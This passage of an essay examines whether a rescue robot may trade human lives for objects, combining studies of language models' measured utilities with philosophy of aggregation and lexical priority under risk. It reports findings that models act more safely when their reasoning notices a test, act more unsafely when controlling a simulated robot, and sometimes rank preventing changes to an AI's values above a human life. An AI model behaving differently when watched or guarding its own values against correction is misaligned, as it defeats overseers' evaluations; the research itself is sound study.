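Suppose doubling the number of lives saved raises utility by only 0.1, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. A utility difference of 0.33 between two countries then produces an exchange rate of ten to one. If doubling the number raised utility by 0.5, the same difference would produce a rate of only 1.6 to one. An extreme exchange rate can therefore mean that the model strongly prefers one group, or that it has a slight preference and its utility depends little on the number of lives saved. People's stated values also depend little on numbers, as we saw when people gave similar answers for very different quantities.

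Using a logarithmic curve also means assuming that every doubling adds the same amount of utility, so going from one life to two is worth as much as going from one million to two million. The logarithm rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit, so if a is above zero for vases, some number of vases must be worth as much as a person.

Suppose that a fitted curve gives one vase a utility of 0 and adds 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of vases, and that one person has a utility of 4. On this curve, 100 million vases are worth as much as a person. If the researchers asked only about quantities up to 10,000 vases, which have a utility of 2, a curve that matched the first one up to that point and then levelled off at 3 would fit the answers equally well. On the second curve, no number of vases would be worth a person. Whether enough vases can outweigh a person would then depend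 on the researchers' choice of curve rather than on the model's answers.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curve often fits very well. They dropped any good whose utilities were too far from the curve, so a good whose value levelled off sharply might not appear in the results.

Forcing the model to choose can also make an inability to compare two options look like indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model with no clear preference tends to answer with the same letter whichever order the options appear in. They average the answers from the two orders and treat the result as indifference, which makes their formula fit the model's other choices better. But a model that could not compare a life with a painting might answer in the same way, and the method would record that it considered them equally good.

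### Rates that change with the task

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same when they translated or reworded the questions, relabelled the options or put unrelated software logs before the questions. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the results would also hold when the task changed. They gave five models the same choices both as standalone questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The choices covered 50 outcomes, including preventing deaths, receiving money, saving animals and stopping changes to the model's own values.

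The rankings hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. The exchange rates were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates varied the most, by a factor of 3.68. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as one outcome's utility divided by another's, with "no change" set to zero. Mazeika and colleagues instead look for quantities with equal utility, so comparing the two sets of results is less direct. A ratio of utilities can vary widely when the denominator is close to zero, which may help explain why the threshold for the most variable 5% of pairs, averaged across the five models, was a factor of about 38.

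A factor of two or three would not matter much if a model valued a person a billion times as highly as a vase, but it could change which of two outcomes ranks higher if the model valued them almost equally. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing the death of one person for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. An auditor who had used only the plain questions would have missed these rankings.

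### Rates that do not predict behaviour

Even a stable exchange rate would matter only if it affected what the model did. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility just over 60% of the time. This is evidence that the utilities are connected to the models' answers, but they failed to predict many of them.

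Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect how well they work. They measured the preferences of seven models in the same way, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a country that the model ranked high or low.

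If the models cared about these outcomes, they should have written better entries for the ones they preferred. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake chose the entry for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Telling the models to make a strong effort reliably improved the entries in 25 of the 28, so they were able to do better.

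This is good evidence against treating measured utilities as motives in general. It is weaker evidence about the robot, which has to choose between two outcomes rather than decide how hard to work. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues, where models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. The models also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so the stakes sometimes mattered.

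*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The models played three games in which players could gain at the expense of the group or the environment. The estimates allow for short-sighted planning and random mistakes, so that a model that planned badly would not automatically look selfish.

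Preferences measured by 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played, but preferences estimated from one game did help predict play in the others. Abels and colleagues take this to mean that the models' behaviour reflects some real preferences that the standard tests miss. If so, an auditor would learn more about a rescue robot by watching how it handles other emergencies than by asking it to compare lives with objects.

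*HarvestBench* (2026) takes a similar approach with animals. The agent's instructions do not mention the animals, and avoiding them uses extra fuel, so the test measures how much fuel the agent will give up to avoid killing them. Four of the models had also taken another animal welfare test, which checks whether a model raises a harm that nobody has pointed out. The two tests ranked these four models differently, with Gemini 2.5 Flash first in the other test and last in *HarvestBench*.

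Recent models also behave differently when they control a robot. *SayDo* (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the same hazardous tasks in conversation and in a robot simulation. Across six of these tasks, the models chose an unsafe action in 14% of trials when they imagined the situation in a chat and in 42% when they controlled the simulated robot. In a task about a spilled culture, the figure rose from 37% to 98%.

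The models may also behave better when they notice they are being tested. In *SayDo*, they acted unsafely in 29% of the trials where their reasoning mentioned an evaluation and 38% of those where it did not. Some models noticed more often than others, which could explain part of the gap, but the same pattern appeared within each of the three models that noticed often enough to compare. An exchange rate that an auditor measures in an obvious test may therefore be more favourable to people than the one the robot uses in a real fire.

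## Whether any number of trivial goods can outweigh a life

An auditor can find out how many objects a robot would exchange for a person, but not whether any such number is acceptable. Philosophers have mostly argued about this using headaches instead of objects. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) asks whether enough people having a mild headache for an hour could be worse than one innocent person dying. Many people think no number of headaches would be enough, but Norcross argues that their other beliefs commit them to accepting that some number would be.

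### From a death to headaches in small steps

It is hard to believe that one sprained ankle is worse than billions of mild headaches, so enough headaches must be worse than a sprain. In the same way, enough sprains are worse than a broken ankle, and enough broken ankles are worse than some more serious injury. The comparisons continue up to severe mutilation, and enough mutilations seem worse than a death.

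Norcross leaves the numbers open. If a thousand cases of each harm are worse than one case of the next harm up, the chain might run as follows:

- 1,000 mutilations are worse than one death.
- 1 million lost fingers are worse than 1,000 mutilations.
- 1 billion broken ankles are worse than 1 million lost fingers.
- 1 trillion sprained ankles are worse than 1 billion broken ankles.
- 1 quadrillion headaches are worse than 1 trillion sprained ankles.

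If "worse than" is transitive, a quadrillion headaches are worse than one death. That is about 120,000 headaches for each person alive, or roughly four a day for eighty years. The argument requires the number of headaches to be finite, but it could be far larger than the number in any choice people actually face.

One objection is that deaths and headaches cannot be compared. Norcross replies that this does not support the objectors' view that it is wrong to sacrifice the person and right to let the headaches continue. If neither outcome is better and the two are not equal either, there is no reason to treat the choices differently.

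Another way is to reject a link in the chain, most plausibly the first, and hold that one death is worse than any number of mutilations. But then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, and Norcross doubts that anyone who thinks seriously about this can believe it.

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels question transitivity instead. Norcross imagines a tram driver who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whatever the driver chooses, another option would have been better.

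Norcross also distrusts our intuitions about very large numbers. In a case adapted from Temkin, we compare two years of torture with a hangnail that lasts 32 million years, in lives of equal length. The torture seems far worse, but it takes up the same share of that life as 2.6 minutes would of an eighty-year life. Knutsson (2016) quotes Derek Parfit's reply to this kind of objection, that we can understand the claim that no number would be enough even if we can't imagine the numbers. Doubt about large numbers also affects Norcross's own chain, since nobody can picture a trillion sprained ankles.

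### Speed limits

Norcross also argues that we already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, but it would make a great many journeys slightly longer. Most people do not think the government is obliged to impose it. Those who do may still not think the government is obliged to impose a limit of 30 or ban private cars.

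Norcross examines eight possible differences between this policy and killing someone to cure headaches, and rejects them all. One is that we don't know in advance who will die on the roads, but he replies that a governor who bombs a city with a few unidentified survivors still wrongs them. Another is that drivers choose to take the risk, but many of the victims are children, and others die from the pollution.

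Someone might also object that the government only lets road users die, whereas the headache case involves killing. Norcross answers with the example of Fred, who is taking the only cure for a town's headaches there by train. He will miss the train if he stops to save a drowning baby. Letting the baby drown seems about as bad as killing someone to cure the headaches. The robot in the burning building is in Fred's position, since it lets the person die rather than killing them.

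A more promising difference is how the danger is spread. A higher speed limit gives each driver a tiny extra risk and a benefit they might think worth it, while Fred leaves one baby to certain death. Norcross (1998) gives a shorter argument that uses small risks. Its first premise is that one death is better than five million people each facing a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill about five of them on average. Its second premise is that the five million facing this risk is better than each of them having a moderate headache for 24 hours. It follows that one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

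This argument is harder to reject than the longer chain. It has only two steps, and five million is about the population of a large city. Rejecting the first step means saving one person instead of about five others. Rejecting the second means holding that avoiding a day's headache is not worth a one-in-a-million risk of death, although people take such risks for smaller benefits.

In the same way, a robot that accepts small risks to people to save objects will exchange lives for objects over enough fires.

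### The transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives the best-known case on the other side. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where fallen equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to stop broadcasting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injuries will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many people are watching.

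Scanlon argues that we must be able to justify our actions to each person separately. Jones can object to an hour of agony, and each viewer can object to missing fifteen minutes of football. No viewer's objection is nearly as strong as his, and viewers may not add their objections together, because no one person suffers the combined loss.

This approach also offers a reply to the argument from speed limits. Scanlon would allow a company to build new transmitters even if it could predict that some workers would be hurt, as long as it took reasonable precautions. Each worker then faces a small risk, which is easier to justify to that worker than leaving Jones where he is would be to justify to Jones. But the five million people from Norcross's second argument also face only small risks. If we compare each of them separately with the person facing certain death, we save that person and lose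 about five others.

One-to-one comparison has problems even when the outcomes are certain. Scanlon can explain why we should save two people instead of one, because if we ignored the second person, they could complain that their life had made no difference to the decision. But suppose we can save either one person from death or a thousand from paralysis. Each person facing paralysis has a weaker complaint than the person who would die, so one-to-one comparison favours saving the one, though many people would help the thousand. Scanlon was open to counting lesser harms together if they were serious enough to be relevant to the greater one.

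### Adding only comparable claims

This idea is now called limited aggregation. According to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, Frances Kamm first outlined it and Alex Voorhoeve worked it out in detail. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), Voorhoeve tries to explain two common judgments. The first is that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death. The second is that we should save one person from death before saving any number of people from a very minor harm.

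In *On Limited Aggregation*, Patrick Tomlin sets out the rules of Voorhoeve's view. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help, and the claim is stronger if they would gain more or are worse off to begin with. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with. We then add up the relevant claims on each side and help the side with the larger total.

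To decide which claims are relevant, Voorhoeve asks what people may do for themselves. You might be allowed to save your own arm instead of a stranger's life, but not to cure your own headache and let the stranger die. A third party should ignore your claim if you could not permissibly put it ahead of the stranger's yourself.

Voorhoeve's test gives appealing answers, but Schönherr (2018), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, doubts that it explains them. People may favour their own arms because the arms are theirs, but a rescuer choosing between strangers has no such reason. The fact that I am not allowed to put my headache first also doesn't show that a rescuer should give it no weight. The rescuer could give it a tiny weight in proportion to its strength, and enough tiny weights would outweigh a life. *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017) offers a revised test,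 in which a claim counts only if we could sympathise with the person's wish to put it first.

The rules also produce some strange choices, as figures from Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* illustrate. Hart ranks four harms: death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger. Two claims at one level match one claim at the level above, and claims are relevant to harms up to two levels above them. Five limbs then outweigh one death, since four would match it. A thousand fingers outweigh five limbs, since ten would match them. But no number of fingers outweighs a death, so the choices form a cycle. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve has not solved the problems this pattern creates.

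Under Voorhoeve's rules, a robot that could save only one of the three groups should save the limbs, because the threat of death makes the fingers irrelevant. If it became impossible to save the dying person, the robot should switch to the fingers. Its choice between limbs and fingers would therefore depend on whether it could save the dying person, even though it was not going to do so.

Hart considers the objection in Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) the biggest problem for limited aggregation. Suppose a robot can save either one person from death or a thousand people from each losing a finger, and it rightly saves the one. Then a hundred people who would each lose a limb join the dying person's group, and five more such people join the other group. On some versions of limited aggregation, the five limbs now outweigh the death and the thousand fingers outweigh the hundred limbs, so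 the robot switches to the second group, even though the first gained twenty times as many people who would lose a limb.

Hart agrees that any version with this result should be abandoned. The remaining versions have another problem, which appears when two decisions are combined.

| Decision | First group | Second group | Group to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward 1 | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | Second |
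| Ward 2 | 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | Second |
| Both wards together | 1 death and 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | First |

The second group wins each decision separately but loses when the decisions are combined. Hart shows that every version of limited aggregation has this problem, but argues that it does not refute the view. A football team can have the better player in every position and still lose because the other side plays well together. Claims can also affect one another, since a lost finger matters less when the alternative is someone's death.

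The football analogy shows that values need not add up, but the effect is more troubling in a hospital. Merging the wards, so that the hospital makes one decision instead of two, would change who gets help. It would not change anyone's injuries or what would happen to them without treatment.

Horton has also argued that limited aggregation goes wrong in cases that involve risk and a series of decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the same conflict arises without risk. Wu keeps limited aggregation and gives up some principles about how choices at different times should fit together. That may be right, but a robot makes decisions one after another, so its designer would have to work out what replaces those principles.

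### Superior goods

Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, accepts that harms can be added together but denies that any number of headaches could be as bad as losing a good life. As Schönherr explains the view, death interferes with the projects that shape a person's whole life, such as becoming a musician, while a mild headache does not. On this view, no number of harms that leave everyone's projects intact is as bad as one harm that ruins a project.

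The view that no number of headaches can outweigh a death requires a sharp line somewhere between the two, and Schönherr argues that no line is plausible. In one example, Bob wants to be a trombonist, but a headache from the noise would make him take up the flute, his second choice. The alternative is to give everyone headaches almost bad enough to interfere with their plans. Dorsey's view seems to favour sparing Bob, but few people would agree.

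In *First steps in an axiology of goals*, Dorsey (2011) calls the earlier claim "far too strong". Dorsey's example is John Buchan, a novelist and politician. No amount of small pleasures could have made up for a life with no such projects, but once Buchan was a successful writer, enough pleasures could have made up for not entering politics. Applied to rescue, this reasoning would protect some people better than others. It might not protect someone who has finished their life's work and has only weeks to live.

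Dorsey has moved from strong to weak superiority. One good is strongly superior to another if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other. It is weakly superior if some number of its units, perhaps more than one, is better than any number of units of the other.

In *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved that a series of small steps can lead from a strongly superior good to an inferior one without any good in the series being strongly superior to the next. Their example has three goods, which we can call saving a life, a leg and a finger. The first unit of each is worth 5, 3 and 2, respectively. Each further unit of a good adds half as much as the one before, so the total value of each good has a limit.

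| Good | One | Two | Three | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Leg | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Finger | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

Three legs are worth more than one life, and three fingers are worth more than one leg. But the total value of any number of fingers is never more than 4, and a life is worth at least that much, so no number of fingers outweighs a life.

It therefore doesn't follow that enough fingers outweigh a life just because enough legs outweigh a life and enough fingers outweigh a leg. It takes at least three legs to outweigh the life, and no number of fingers outweighs three legs. *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) applies the result to pain. Someone could believe that three seconds of torture are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but that one second is not. The sequence from one stubbed toe to one, two and then three seconds of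 torture has no sudden jump, because enough instances of each harm outweigh one instance of the next.

Norcross's chain avoids this mistake because it compares whole groups, such as a million lost fingers with a thousand mutilations. The example can block the chain only if one of those comparisons is false in it. Two legs are worth 4.5, more than any number of fingers, so legs are weakly superior to fingers.

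Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved that if the ordering is complete and transitive, and the first good in a chain is weakly superior to the last, then at least one good in the chain is weakly superior to the next. Suppose that lives are weakly superior to fingers, meaning that some number m of lives is better than any number of fingers, but that lives are not weakly superior to legs. Some number of legs is then at least as good as m lives, and so is better than any number of fingers. Legs are therefore weakly superior to fingers. Repeating this argument proves the result for longer chains.

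The two philosophers disagreed about what this implies. If weak superiority between neighbouring goods is implausible, we should also doubt that it holds between the goods at opposite ends of the chain. But if it can hold between goods that differ only slightly, the chain argument is much weaker.

The escape is unavailable if the ordering satisfies a condition that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call independence, which is different from the axiom about lotteries. The condition requires that replacing any part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. The example violates it because three fingers are better than one leg, but replacing each of three legs with three fingers lowers the total from 5.25 to about 3.99.

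If independence holds, and two legs are at least as good as a life and two fingers are at least as good as a leg, then four fingers are at least as good as a life. The chain stops only if one good is strongly superior to the next. Additive value functions satisfy independence, so a designer who adds values and accepts a finite exchange rate at every step must also accept one between the first good and the last.

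Limiting the total value of a good also has a drawback. The billionth person's headache hurts as much as the first person's, but would count for almost nothing. This is much less of a problem for vases, since only the people who care about a vase feel its loss.

### When the small goods are objects

Everything in Norcross's chain, from a headache through many intermediate harms to death, is bad for a person. Breaking a vase doesn't harm the vase, so to extend the chain to the storeroom, we would have to include the people who own or use the objects. The next step down from a headache might then be a person's disappointment at losing a vase.

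The total then depends on how much people lose, not on how many objects burn or how many features a designer scores. If 1,200 chairs belong to one insured company, their loss may inconvenience only a few people. In the illustrative chain, a quadrillion headaches were needed to outweigh a death. If ten lost vases are as bad as one headache, ten quadrillion vases would be needed. Even if Norcross is right that some number exists, the chain does not justify a designer in setting it at 1,000.

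Under limited aggregation, only individuals whose wellbeing is at stake have claims. The objects therefore have none, and their owners' claims are too weak to count against a death, so the robot should save the person. If no one is in the building, no stronger claim competes with the owners' claims, and the robot should save the storeroom. No fixed weight for objects, zero or positive, could produce both results.

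In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant made the classic distinction between people and objects, holding that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent. A chair has a market price because it meets a need, and an ornament has what Kant called a fancy price because it pleases someone. People have dignity because they can act on moral principles they give themselves, and nothing is equivalent to them.

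The distinction does not settle the debate about headaches, because everyone who has a headache also has dignity. It applies more directly to the robot, because any finite exchange rate between a person and vases makes some number of vases equivalent to the person.

But dignity is hard to turn into a rule for choosing. If no one has an equivalent, it isn't obvious why the robot should save two people instead of one. Giving each person infinite value doesn't help. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that any chance of an infinitely valuable prize then has the same infinite expected value. A robot that chose by expected value would rank a 1% chance of rescuing the person equal to a 99% chance. Strict priority for people avoids that result but has other difficulties with small risks.

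### Three ways an object can matter

Some people think a great painting is valuable in itself, even if nobody will ever see it again. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could see either. If they are right, we cannot use Norcross's chain to work out how many paintings outweigh a death, because no series of slightly lesser harms to people leads to the loss of an unseen painting. Anyone who would let a person die to save paintings has to defend that choice directly.

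Leaving a person to burn for the sake of such a painting would be monstrous. The person would lose everything, and nobody else would be better off. A curator who chooses to run into a burning museum is different, because they risk their own life for something they care about.

Most objects matter because people use them, but leaving someone to die so that others can keep their chairs is still monstrous, unless Norcross is right and the number of people affected is almost unimaginably large. Small risks are easier to justify. Few people object to warehouses employing people to move furniture, even though some of them will have fatal accidents, if the work is reasonably safe and the workers have agreed to do it. Objects also matter more when people depend on them. If the storeroom holds the tools fifty families use to earn their living, losing it might be serious enough to weigh against severe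 injuries, though probably not against a death.

If the objects would save other lives, the robot faces an ordinary trade-off between lives, which requires no exchange rate between people and objects. Suppose the storeroom holds the only antivenom in the region, and twenty people will die without it. Most people would accept that the robot should save the antivenom, however terrible it is to leave the person behind. Each of the twenty has as strong a claim to be saved as that person does.

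Money makes this case harder to separate from the others. If a painting would sell for $1 million and a charity could save a life for $5,000, selling the painting could pay to save 200 people. Saving the painting would then resemble saving the antivenom, but only if someone would actually sell it and give the money to the charity. Owners usually have other plans for their paintings, and a robot that assumed they would sell and donate could justify leaving someone behind to save almost anything valuable.

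A reward of 1 point per undamaged object gives a vial of antivenom the same value as a teacup. As with the crate of medicine, no single weight for the vial would be right in every fire. The designer should instead score the lives that depend on it, using the same scale as for the person in the building.

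## Giving people strict priority, and the problem of risk

A designer who rejects every exchange rate between people and vases can instead give people strict priority and count objects only to break ties. In the burning building, the robot then carries out the person whether the storeroom holds 400 objects or 400 million. Most of the trouble with strict priority arises because a real robot rarely knows what will happen to anyone, and two options almost never carry exactly the same risk to people.

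### An order that no single number can represent

The word "lexicographic" comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters match. With two attributes, (x, y) ranks above (x′, y′) if

x > x′, or x = x′ and y > y′

Let x be the person's chance of survival and y the fraction of the storeroom that survives, where both can take any value from 0 to 1. Debreu showed in 1954 that if the person has strict priority, no function U can give each pair a single number so that better pairs always get higher numbers.

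The proof starts by assuming that such a U exists. For any chance of survival x, saving the whole storeroom is better than saving none of it, so U(x, 1) is higher than U(x, 0), leaving a gap between them on the number line. Gaps for different values of x can't overlap. For example, a 51% chance of survival with nothing saved ranks above a 50% chance with everything saved, so the whole gap for 51% lies above the whole gap for 50%. Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, so each value of x can be matched with a different fraction. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so this matching is impossible and U can't exist.

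The proof depends on x varying continuously. If the robot knew every outcome in advance, x could take only two values, one if the person lives and one if the person dies, so only two gaps would have to fit on the number line. A single number can therefore represent strict priority when outcomes are certain, but not when the robot has to compare chances of survival.

### Expected utility with a list of numbers

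In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed what remains of expected utility theory without the continuity axiom. As Shakerinava and colleagues restate his theorem, preferences between lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when we can represent them by assigning each outcome a list of numbers. To compare two lotteries, we average each number separately, then compare the averages in order, moving to the next only if there is a tie. If continuity also holds, one number per outcome is enough, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

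Different lists can produce the same ranking. A designer can change the zero point and unit of each number, and can also add any multiple of an earlier number to a later one, without changing the ranking. For example, adding a million times the person's number to the objects' number makes no difference, because the objects' number matters only when options tie on the person's number. But adding even a billionth of the objects' number to the person's number would create an exchange rate, and enough objects could then outweigh the person.

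Hausner's theorem does not specify the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if there is only one kind of unsafe outcome and any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. They call this axiom Safety First. Preferences between safe lotteries must still satisfy continuity.

The axiom compares risky lotteries only with safe ones, but independence extends it to pairs of risky ones. Suppose option A has a 10% chance of killing the person and option B has a 30% chance. Independence lets us ignore the 10% chance of death they share. In the remaining 90%, A is safe and B has a 2 in 9 chance of death, so Safety First ranks A higher. The same argument works for any two different risks.

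If an option has a probability p of the person's death, and u is the average utility of the outcomes in which the person survives, its two-part utility is

(−p, (1 − p) × u)

These preferences violate continuity. Suppose that in the best outcome the person lives and 400 objects are intact, in the middle outcome the person lives and no objects are intact, and in the worst outcome the person dies. No gamble between the best and worst outcomes is equal in value to the middle one, because the gamble is worse if it carries any chance of death and better if it carries none.

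For decisions made over time, Shakerinava and colleagues also assume that past events do not affect preferences about the future. If q is the probability that the rest of the history is safe, an event with reward r adds only q × r to the second number. When the person is certain to die, q is zero, so the robot no longer gains by saving objects while the person slowly dies.

Strict priority also keeps a convenient property of ordinary rewards. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, some policy is best from every starting point and always takes the same action in the same state. It picks the action whose list of expected returns ranks highest in lexicographic order. Policies that maximise one reward subject to a limit on another can lack this property and may have to choose at random.

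The proof assumes that discounting shrinks every number in the list, but the safety number in the two-part utility does not shrink, because a death counts the same whenever it happens. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover this case. Its conclusion still holds if the second number is discounted. A robot that always takes an action with the lowest achievable long-run risk will achieve that risk, so the designer can delete all other actions and solve what remains as an ordinary problem with a single discounted reward.

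### Learning with priorities

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári brought lexicographic goals into reinforcement learning in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998). Skalse, Hammond, Griffin and Abate extended the approach in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which presents two families of algorithms with proofs of convergence. One family learns the value of each action. The robot would estimate, for every action, the person's chance of survival and the number of objects saved. It would then keep only the actions with the highest chance of survival and choose the one that saves the most objects. The other family adjusts the policy directly, improving performance on a lower-priority goal only as far as the higher-priority goals allow.

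Others have used the same idea for city driving and for tasks specified in formal logic, but Shakerinava and colleagues describe lexicographic optimisation as still challenging. One reason is that estimates learned from trial and error contain noise. Two equally safe actions might have estimated survival chances of 0.9731 and 0.9730, and a robot that took these figures literally would choose the first without considering the objects. Practical algorithms therefore usually treat nearly equal values as tied, and someone has to decide how close two values must be to count as a tie.

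### Why an infinite penalty is not the same thing

Keeping a single number and making the penalty for a death infinite fails in the same way as giving each person infinite value. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates this with a patient who will die without treatment. A doctor has three medications, each of which would cure the disease but might cause a fatal reaction.

| Option | Chance of death | Expected utility with an infinite penalty | Expected utility as a list |
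|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Certain | −∞ | (−1, 0) |
| First medication | 20% | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Second medication | 1% | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| Third medication | 1 in 100 million | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |

The doctor should obviously give the third medication, but the infinite penalty makes all four options equally good. It also makes two deaths no worse than one. With a list instead, the person's number stays finite and the third medication ranks highest.

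This also answers the worry that strict priority would forbid everything, since almost every action carries some risk to someone. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, imagines being forced to play Russian roulette on someone with either five or six bullets in the revolver. Both actions wrong the victim, but five bullets give them some chance of survival. We can use a theory that compares the available options to choose between them, even when every option is terrible.

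### Objects never count

The list ranks the medications correctly because any difference in risk, however small, determines the order, so its second number almost never affects a ranking.

Suppose shutting the storeroom's fire doors first would raise the person's risk of death by one in a billion. Under strict priority, the robot leaves the doors open, even if 400 million objects will burn. The designer wanted objects to matter when people were equally safe either way, but probabilities calculated from sensors and models are almost never exactly equal.

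Strict priority for people can keep the robot from protecting the storeroom even when the building is empty. The robot has searched every room and found no one, but it could have missed a child in a cupboard. Searching again has perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a life, and protecting the storeroom has none, so the robot keeps searching and lets the storeroom burn as long as another search offers any chance of finding someone. Giving objects a weight of zero would produce nearly the same behaviour with much simpler mathematics.

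Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who gives one consideration strict priority over another must choose between three ways of handling risk:

- **Zero tolerance:** any chance of harm to the higher good settles the choice.
- **Maximal tolerance:** strict priority applies only when the harm is certain, and enough of the lesser good can outweigh any smaller chance.
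- **A risk threshold:** strict priority applies above some probability t, and below it enough of the lesser good can justify the risk.

A robot that tolerates no risk to people keeps searching the cupboards. But if people have priority only when harm is certain, the priority is pointless, since harm is almost never certain. With enough objects in the storeroom, the robot would then accept a 99.9% chance of the person's death.

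Some philosophers try to make zero tolerance more workable by forbidding only intended harm. A bomber pilot may not know whether civilians will die, but presumably knows whether he is trying to kill them. Huemer replies that the pilot still needs to know how likely his targets must be to be innocent before the prohibition applies, so he faces the same three options. Forbidding only intended harm would not protect the person in the fire either, because a robot that goes to the storeroom does not intend anyone's death.

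### Two small risks that add up to a large one

That leaves the threshold, which is how most people would fix the robot. Suppose the designer sets it at 1%. The storeroom has an east door and a west door, and shutting either one delays the rescue enough to add a 0.8% risk of death. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one delay proves fatal is

1 − 0.992 × 0.992 = 0.0159, or about 1.6%

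The risk at each door is below the threshold, so with enough objects behind each, the robot may shut either door, whether or not it shuts the other. But it may not shut both. Huemer thinks this violates an obvious principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The principle does not apply when the effect of one act depends on the other, as with a bomb that is defused by cutting either of two wires but explodes if both are cut. Shutting one door does not change the effect of shutting the other.

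Thresholds can also make the robot do too little. Suppose two distant rooms each have a 0.8% chance of containing someone, and the robot can either search both or protect the storeroom. If it considers each search separately, the chance of finding someone is too low to justify giving up the objects. But the two searches together have about a 1.6% chance of finding someone, which is above the threshold, so the robot has to do both. Huemer makes the same point about donating to two struggling artists, each with slightly too small a chance of producing a masterpiece.

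The designer could apply the threshold to the robot's total risk instead. This works for two doors but not over a long career of risky choices. Huemer's example is a legal system that must never knowingly punish the innocent. Suppose the threshold is again 1%, and each person convicted has a one in 100,000 chance of being innocent. After 1,006 convictions, the chance that at least one of them is innocent passes 1%. After a million, it is about 99.995%. A limit on total risk would therefore rule out almost any system of criminal justice for a large country.

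A limit on total risk also raises the question of whose risks to count. If each jury has its own limit, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence needs stronger evidence in its next trial than a new jury would. Similarly, a robot that had shut many fire doors would have to start leaving them open, though its owner could avoid this by buying another robot with its own limit. If all robots share one limit, a robot in Berlin might have to let a storeroom burn because another robot had shut a door in Tokyo.

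Another possibility is to limit the risk to each person separately, so that two doors that endanger different people are acceptable together. But Huemer shows that this rule can lead to far more innocent deaths. Suppose a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is 10% per person, the soldier has to destroy a city, because shooting the man exceeds the limit, while each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%.

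Huemer's solution is to give up strict priority. If harm that is sure to happen has a finite weight W, a probability p of that harm has weight p × W, and none of these puzzles arises. But this is how the original robot worked, so enough objects would again outweigh the person. Anyone who rejects every exchange rate still has to find a better threshold or accept the puzzles.

### Where a threshold could come from

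A threshold also seems arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a risk of 0.99% should be acceptable and one of 1.01% forbidden. Several philosophers have tried to find a principled basis for a threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls ignoring very improbable outcomes "discounting" and cites eight works on how it could help moral theories with absolute rules.

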